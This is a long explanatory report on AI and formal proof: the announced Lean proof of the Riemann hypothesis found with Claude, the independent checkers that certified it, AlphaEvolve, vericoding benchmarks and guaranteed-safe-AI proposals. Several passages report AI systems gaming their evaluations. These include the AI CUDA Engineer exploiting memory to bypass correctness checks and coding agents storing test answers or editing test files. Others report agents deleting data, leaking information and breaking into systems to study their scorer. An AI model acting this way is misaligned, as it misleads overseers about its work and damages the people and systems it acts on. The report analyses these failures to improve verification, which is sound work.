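| Existence of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |
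| A composition result for a digital-signature scheme | 9 | 8 |

The list for Carleson's theorem is very short because the statement uses mostly standard concepts, even though the proof is enormous. The tool removes almost nothing from the list for the signature scheme, which has a small proof built on the project's own definitions. Across five theorems from that project, it removed an average of 27% of the items, compared with 94–99% in the three projects that consist mainly of proofs.

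The risk of overlooking a fault grows with the number of items, although reading time may not, since one definition can take longer to understand than ten others. If each item has an independent 1% chance of containing a fault that the reader overlooks, the chance of at least one such fault is about 5% for a list of five and about 61% for a list of 94. Research that introduces new concepts will tend to produce longer lists. Formal Conjectures already needs 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks.

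The count also leaves out Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai treat as trusted. For the false claim that some real number satisfies 1/x = −x, the reading list would contain only the claim itself, and a reader who didn't know Lean's convention for division by zero would find nothing wrong with it. With the Poincaré conjecture, the missing condition belonged in a definition that the statement used, so someone who read only the theorem could not have noticed that it was missing.

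## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis: verified before it was understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model, and published it as Lean code with a four-page note instead of a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, although nobody, including Alpöge, yet understood all of it.

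### What the hypothesis claims

The Riemann zeta function begins as a sum, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …, which is finite when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the number's *real part*.) The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line. The first 10 trillion do, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*.

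The zeros matter because they control how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes below a trillion can be off by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion primes. If a zero were off the line, the estimate would have much larger errors for some larger numbers.

### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on 6 October, according to the timeline in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He tried several approaches, turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods. By the next day he had extended the result to a generalized version of the hypothesis. He says that he chose the directions, but that Claude was well ahead of him by the end.

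Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His proof uses differentiation, which works on polynomials but not on whole numbers. Alpöge replaced differentiation with a chain of mathematical transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be.

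Not much else is public about how the work was organised. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and the published accounts don't describe a tree search or any other harness. Anthropic has said more about an earlier project, in which Claude formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents worked from a plan of smaller theorems and finished in a little under two weeks, after generating about six billion tokens. The Riemann project may have used a similar setup, but this is a guess.

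Alpöge released only the finished Lean code, so outsiders can't see which approaches Claude tried and abandoned. AlphaProof's search tree would have shown them.

### Checking the statement

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). It lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

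To show how the statement can go wrong, Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the claim is false when a = b = c = 0.

Alpöge didn't have to write the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. The claim is that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. Counting 0 as a natural number causes no problem here, because n = 0 gives −2, the first of the zeros that Riemann left out. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, although Lean assigns it one, as it does for division by zero.

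The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis only if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, `riemannZeta`, is correct. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe building the theory of such functions in Mathlib and using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that work, long before anyone had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the definition could be adjusted to fit.

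Other famous problems are much harder to check in this way. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that the code proves it.

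The remaining check was whether Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. The program comparator and a comparison mode in the checker con-leche both matched the statement in this file to the one Alpöge had proved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log of the checks, found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in use were identical to the official copies, so the release had not changed the meaning of `riemannZeta`.

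### Checking the proof

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records the other steps, most of which he completed on the day of the announcement:

1. **Compile the source.** All 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, compiled without an error.
2. **List the axioms.** The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which also rules out placeholders.
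3. **Export the proof.** A program writes every definition, statement and proof term into one data file, which takes up about 61.6 GB.
4. **Run independent checkers.** Each one reads the exported or compiled proof and checks the inferences again.

Compiling a Lean file runs its tactics, which could in principle tamper with the surrounding software. A checker instead reads the exported file, which contains no code to run, so even a malicious author could interfere with the checker only through the proof itself.

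Anyone can repeat these steps, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export. One rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched the original byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

| Checker | Written in | What it checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's own kernel | C++ | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
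| nanoda | Rust | Full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |

A few runs had problems. lean4lean hit its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche handled the definition and accepted the proof.

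The public record is also slightly inconsistent. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but ENTER.CO reports that Sutherland's runs with the official kernel were still unfinished on 22 November. Somebody else may have completed one earlier, since many people were working on it. The inconsistency hardly affects the case for the proof, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and two other checkers had accepted the whole export.

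### Checkers that come with a proof

Running several checkers is not a complete defence because, as Kumar showed, a single false proof can exploit a different bug in each. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, decided that the remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his earlier attempt, which began in July. That program justified each of its steps in a separate system of set theory. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

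con-leche does without that bookkeeping because it comes with one general proof that covers every proof it might accept. The proof interprets each type in Lean as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. A proposition is a type too, and its proofs are its members. A false proposition corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of it would have to be a member of a set that has none. If everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, it can't accept a proof of a false statement. This also answers the worry that Lean's logic, as opposed to its software, might contain a contradiction, provided that the set theory in the interpretation is itself consistent.

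de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out a remaining risk: the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug that affected both would be a remarkable coincidence.

The checking was partly circular, because Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. According to de Moura, who created Lean, Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that approved the proof, and con-leche's soundness proof. Breitner supervised this work closely, and Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. A sceptic would have had a fair complaint if con-leche had been the only checker, but nanoda and Lean's own kernel are older programs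 that don't depend on it, and other people reproduced the results. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* quotes Sutherland's estimate that the chance of something being wrong is "approximately zero". That seems fair, given how short the statement is and how many checkers the proof has passed.

The same procedure may not work for much longer proofs. Alpöge's code is about seven times the size of Mathlib, but de Moura mentions another Lean project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He writes that the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far.

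### Nobody has read it

Reading the code would take about 12 working years at five seconds a line and eight hours a day. The version in ordinary language is machine-written and runs to more than 250,000 pages, which is why Alpöge didn't publish it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his admission that he released the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In a footnote to his announcement, reported by Hindustan Times, he says he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary, and warns that it "might make zero sense". He intends to study the argument and write it up properly.

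Claude had earlier proved a new but smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic had Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, work through that argument to understand it while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean. For the full hypothesis, however, the formalization was finished long before anybody could understand the proof.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks. He has also released a draft that explains the methods to other mathematicians. Lean should make the 17-million-line proof somewhat easier to explain, because it records which lemmas each theorem depends on. A reader can work backwards from the main theorem without worrying that a lemma might be false. But the dependencies don't distinguish the new ideas from the routine calculations. The formal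 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long, at 13 million lines. Its readers already had a guide because it follows Andrew Wiles's published argument, but somebody has to write one for the Riemann hypothesis.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford disclosed that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had a 900-page draft proof. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Masullo wrote it without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier, and that mathematicians are still working through it. They still have to check his argument, because the Lean proof shows only that its conclusion is true. If the draft is correct, mathematicians may get a readable proof of the hypothesis without deciphering Claude's.

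The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing doesn't imply doubt about the Lean check, because the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

### The four-colour and Kepler proofs

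Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs before. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases that a computer checked. A formal verification followed only in 2005, as MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes.

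In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Their proof also relied on extensive computer calculations. Xataka recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

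In both cases people knew the strategy from the beginning and had trouble trusting the calculations. Checking the Riemann proof took only about a day, but people still don't understand its strategy. Even before the certification, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. He was about as confident as the Kepler referees were after four years of reading.

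### OpenAI's papers

OpenAI had handled publication differently. In September it announced that its AI agents had resolved the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results the same day, and a public quarrel followed. Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. The researcher called the allegations false. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, but the Riemann proof overshadowed it.

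In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Fewer than half came with any Lean code, and Buzzard reports that three of those without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean catches sign errors inside proofs.

Lean code alone doesn't show that a paper's main theorem has been verified either. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the rest would fail his four tests, but nobody had applied them systematically when he wrote his post.

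These papers present arguments in ordinary mathematical language, which readers often have to check unaided. There is little doubt that Alpöge's proof is correct, but it comes without a readable argument. Publishing both a readable argument and a Lean proof would be better, and it isn't clear that either company had to choose between them.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI in principle but think that formalizing everything as fast as possible would be more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources. They want a coordinated effort instead.

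### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

For some purposes, a verified proof is enough even if nobody understands it. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and their proofs don't depend on why it holds. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast, but the guarantee that it never errs depends on the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Alpöge's proof covers that family, so the guarantee is now unconditional. The proof doesn't cover the broader families of functions that some other theorems need.

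Hales would probably value this kind of use most. A month before the announcement, he wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that what matters to him in mathematics is its consistency and its reliability as a support for science. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* is more resigned, saying that the machine check is as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

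But most mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so few people wanted a proof only to know that it was true. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, hopes a proof will provide "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, but only if it is both correct and understood. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks the formal proof is very likely correct but says that no human understands it yet. On this view, the main benefit is still to come and depends on people like Rubinstein.

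The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published about three hours before the certification, made the sharpest criticism. The group objects that AI companies put technical validity above understanding and accountability, that nobody can take responsibility for such a document, and that no mathematician can confirm it with full certainty. The objection about certainty is weak because it applies to any long proof, and the Kepler referees couldn't offer full certainty either. The point about understanding is true, and Alpöge concedes it. It is harder to say whether anyone is responsible. The author of a paper can normally answer colleagues' questions about it, but Alpöge, who put his name to the proof, can't yet do so for large parts of it.

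The association also objects that mathematicians would have to entrust their research to machines that AI companies control. This doesn't apply to checking the proof, since anyone with a computer with about 50 GB of memory can download the export and run con-leche on it without involving Anthropic. But few mathematicians outside these companies could have produced the proof, and those who want to know what it says may well end up asking Claude.

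## Program search and verified software: the method outside mathematics

Lean could settle whether Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained an exact statement of it. Most software has no exact statement of what it should do. People usually judge a program by running it, which gives a search an objective but establishes much less than a proof does. Some researchers have language models write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, and others hope to extend such proofs to the effects of AI systems on the physical world.

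### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a complete first program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The harness then repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** It picks one program from a database to improve and a few others as inspiration.
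2. **Propose.** It puts their code and scores into a prompt, and a Gemini model suggests passages to replace.
3. **Evaluate.** It runs the edited program on tests of increasing difficulty, so that bad programs drop out early.
4. **Store.** It adds the program and its scores to the database, which keeps a varied population as well as the best programs.

AlphaProof Nexus needs a language model to rank its proof sketches, but AlphaEvolve can measure its candidates directly.

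AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller matrices and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A program can split a 4,096×4,096 matrix into 4×4 arrangements of blocks six times in a row. It then needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer.

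A method of this kind is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. Expanding the brackets gives one coefficient for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer, or 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients in total. The method is correct for all matrices if the 64 combinations that appear in the ordinary formula have a coefficient of 1 and the rest have a coefficient of 0.

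A short program can check the 48 products in a moment, so nobody has to trust Gemini or the search program it wrote. AlphaEvolve evolved that program to search for the products by numerical approximation, and the evaluation code rounds each weight to the nearest whole or half number to rule out numerical error. The check proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but these either did not extend to larger matrices in the same way or worked only in arithmetic modulo 2.

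The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. They also used it to improve how Google schedules jobs in its data centres. A scheduler's score depends on the jobs in the test, so it is a measurement rather than a proof. The `evaluate` function can therefore contain a real checker for one problem and a fallible evaluator for another. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* makes a similar distinction, requiring either a computer-checkable proof or an expert who certifies the result.

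Writing a good `evaluate` function can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would guide the system toward valid solutions.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a similar system, the AI CUDA Engineer. It translated code written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, into CUDA kernels, which are programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (unrelated to Lean's kernel). It then evolved the kernels to run faster. Sakana claimed they ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original PyTorch code.

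Outsiders couldn't reproduce the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then issued a correction. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

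A memory exploit can arise when the evaluation code runs the original program first, frees the memory that held its answer, and gives the same memory to the new program for its output. A new program that does nothing then appears to return the right answer almost instantly. The search cannot distinguish this program from a correct and very fast one, so it stores the program, shows it to the model as an example of success, and builds on it.

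In the paper published with the system, Lange and colleagues called their archive of programs a "verified" dataset, although they had verified the programs by running them. Sakana later reworked the project. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* acknowledges that existing tests for such programs had exploitable loopholes, and introduces a benchmark that varies the test conditions. This makes false speed-ups harder to produce, but the benchmark is still a set of tests.

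### Why passing tests is not a proof

A test runs the program on one input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying all of them at a million a second would take nearly 600,000 years. If a bug affects one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker may search deliberately for an input that triggers the bug.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that testing can typically show only the presence of bugs. They cite Shellshock, a security flaw that remained in the widely used Bash shell for 25 years.

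A test suite is therefore an evaluator in the sense used for chess and Go. It estimates how good a program is, and the estimate can be wrong. Search makes this worse, as it does with model graders of written proofs, because it keeps whatever passes. The simplest incorrect program that passes stores the expected answers to the tests and returns them for the matching inputs.

The usual defence is to hold back some of the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in which they could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. Held-out tests barely improved detection, while a language model that judged the code was highly effective in unambiguous cases. So a second opaque model may catch more cheating than extra tests, though its verdict isn't a proof either. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating is a particularly serious problem with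 agents that can run code or use the internet.

### A program with a proof

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every input, instead of testing it on a sample. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into a *specification*, which formally states what the program must do; an *implementation*, which is the code that runs; and a *proof* that the code meets the specification.

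Everything then depends on the specification. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and requires only that the output be in order. A model can submit this Lean program:

```
def sort (_xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [sort]
```

The function ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem claims that every earlier number in the output is less than or equal to every later one. An empty list contains no pair of numbers that could break this rule, so Lean accepts the proof. The programmer can add requirements one at a time:

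| Requirement added | A wrong program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is in order | Return nothing | Empty list |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only values from the input | Repeat the first value | 3, 3, 3 |
| It contains each value exactly as often as the input does | None | – |

The last version fully determines the output but doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every order until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orders.

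Anyone who tested the program on 3, 1, 2 would have seen at once that the empty list was wrong. Tests therefore complement proofs, because they can expose a requirement that nobody thought to write down, while a proof also covers the inputs left untested.

### How often models can write verified programs

In the task Bursuc and colleagues call *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their quality checks. Besides Lean, it uses Dafny and Verus, two languages designed for verified programs. Verus extends the programming language Rust.

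In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints, such as a fact that stays true through every pass of a loop. An *SMT solver*, a program that automatically decides logical and arithmetic questions, then tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the model has to find the tactics itself.

The harness is a loop in which the model fills in the gaps, a script looks for known ways to bypass the checker, and the checker runs. If the script or the checker finds a problem, the harness returns the errors to the model and the model tries again, usually for up to five attempts. The known bypasses include `sorry` in Lean and `assume(false)` in Verus, which makes anything provable by telling the checker to assume something false. The script also prevents the model from replacing the requirements with a condition that is always true.

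| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did worse in Lean because their Lean training came mostly from mathematics. Verus also has to handle machine-level details, such as numbers too large for the memory reserved for them. Longer solutions failed more often in all three languages. Adding a plain-English description didn't significantly help on the tasks where the researchers tried it, perhaps because the specification already contained what the model needed.

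The researchers then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The checkers had worked correctly, but, as with misformalized theorems, roughly a quarter of these proofs established something other than what the original problem required.

### Tree search against a plain loop

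Scores rose quickly once researchers gave models better tools. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) first reran the old harness on 423 of the Lean specifications, using newer models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them.

Yao then built a simple loop in which the model could reason before it acted, search Mathlib and keep its earlier attempts in the conversation. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the specifications with up to 10 model calls per specification, and 95.0% with up to 50.

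Yao expected a tree search to help further. The hardest group was 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography uses. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, then solved another 22 in the next ten calls. Yao suggests that the model may have stuck with a poor strategy before switching to a better one. A search that tried several strategies early could shorten that delay.

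In his first design, a parent model controls the search. The parent starts up to four copies of the model with different advice, and each works for up to five turns and reports back. The parent can then adopt a partial proof as the new starting point and start more copies. The parent has the same role as the PUCT rule in AlphaProof, but it decides by reasoning in words instead of using a formula.

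| System, with up to 50 calls | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loop | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| Search over conversations, first version | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Search over conversations, final version | 88.2% | 54.8% |

The first design did badly because a partial proof leaves out most of what the model learned while writing it. Each new copy repeated library searches that other copies had already made. With GPT-5.4, the first group of copies made 11.5 searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 in the plain loop.

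In the next design, each node of the tree therefore holds a complete conversation, including failed attempts and error messages. The parent can continue an old conversation or start a new one with fresh advice. In the final version, a new branch can also inherit an earlier conversation, and this change raised GPT-5.4's score from 81.8% to 88.2%.

On the hardest group, the tree search led by 35.5% to 32.3% after 20 calls, but the plain loop led by 87.1% to 72.6% after 50. Yao's explanation is that the parent helps when a task needs a different approach, but interrupts the model when a task needs long refinement of one approach. Both methods used a similar average number of tokens per task, so the plain loop didn't win by using more tokens.

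This fits the results for h1 and the OEIS conjectures, where simple loops also matched or beat more elaborate systems. But the test covers only two models from one company, and Yao warns that GPT-5.4 may have seen some of the tasks in training. He also concludes that the benchmark is nearly saturated, with 95% of the tasks solved. Faults in the specifications now matter more than the remaining failures, particularly since a language model translated two of the three task groups into Lean.

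Verified software is already in use. Yao mentions the operating-system kernel seL4, the compiler CompCert and several cryptographic libraries, each of which took a great deal of expert work. Most benchmark tasks take under 100 lines, so they are a poor test of whether a model can handle projects of that size. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) comes closer to such projects with Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete and repair proofs inside an existing body of Lean code.

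### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes applying this approach to AI systems themselves. It describes a family of methods with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

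Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water. The world model consists of equations for how the dose, the flow and the temperature change the chlorine level. The safety specification requires the level to stay between two limits. The verifier has to prove that it does for every flow and temperature the model allows, whereas a test could cover only some of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that equally dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. They would make developers responsible for showing that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability.

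One objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. A sensor may stick, a valve may corrode, or someone may connect a new pipe. Suppose the proof shows that the risk of harm is one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and improving the proof would hardly reduce it. The problem is far worse for an AI system that talks to people, since its effects depend on what those people decide to do.

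The proposal partly allows for this, because its guarantees are quantitative rather than absolute. A world model can include the chance that a sensor fails, and its developers can assume the worst about anything they don't know. Engineers also rely on imperfect models when they certify aircraft and power stations. This answer is good for the water plant, where people have long experience of what goes wrong, but weaker for a new kind of system in an open environment, because nobody can reliably quantify what the model leaves out.

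Another objection is that nobody can write a complete specification of harm. Even specifying the sorting function took several attempts. Chlorine gas makes water more acidic, and acidic water can dissolve lead from old pipes, but a specification that mentions only chlorine doesn't rule out the lead. "Do no harm" would cover it, but a verifier can't use that phrase because it isn't a mathematical statement.

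A defender can reply that a safety specification only has to exclude particular dangers in a particular use, not describe everything people value, and that engineers can add the lead limit once they know about the danger. Safety rules usually develop this way, but the process depends on people surviving the first failure. The approach therefore seems more convincing for narrow systems with well-understood dangers than for the general agents that cause the most concern.

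The clearest progress by 2026 was in proving properties of software. Max Tegmark, one of the proposal's authors, helped write the vericoding benchmark and supervised Yao's thesis. Neither project needs a model of the physical world, and Yao treats verifying AI systems themselves as a longer-term goal. Verifying the software around an AI system is more realistic. A proof that code cannot escape a sandbox would be useful even if nobody could define harm, although it would hold only if the hardware works as described.

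### Checking outputs and checking actions

A Lean proof has no effect until somebody uses it, so a rejected one wastes only computing time. Program search is slightly riskier because AlphaEvolve has to run a program to score it. A bad program could delete files while being scored, so the harness has to confine it.

An *agent*, a language model that can run commands, change files or send messages, affects the world at every step. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair its payroll program. The agent deletes a table of records while looking for the fault, then writes a correct program with a valid proof. A checker that examines only the program will accept it, even though the records are gone. Yao notes that agents have already taken destructive actions on computer systems and accidentally made sensitive information public.

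Repeated attempts are nearly harmless in mathematics, but they can become dangerous when an attempt can do permanent damage. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of doing such damage, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of doing it at least once, even if the final answer is perfect.

An agent may also affect the process that judges it. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents that had broken into another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. Checking the agents' final answers could not have undone the break-in.

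The alternative is to check each action before it happens. A harness can block commands that aren't on an approved list, or require a person to confirm them. But a series of permitted actions can still do harm. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, and a rule that checks each action separately won't stop it from emailing the records to a stranger. The checker has to track the agent's earlier actions and predict what the next one will cause, which again requires a world model.

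Some actions can be produced as outputs and checked before they take effect. The payroll agent can work on a copy of the database, and the harness can apply its changes to the real one only after a checker has approved them. The agent can then fail as often as a prover does without harming the real records. This works for files and databases, but not for negotiating with a supplier or sending an email, because the agent can't copy the people involved.
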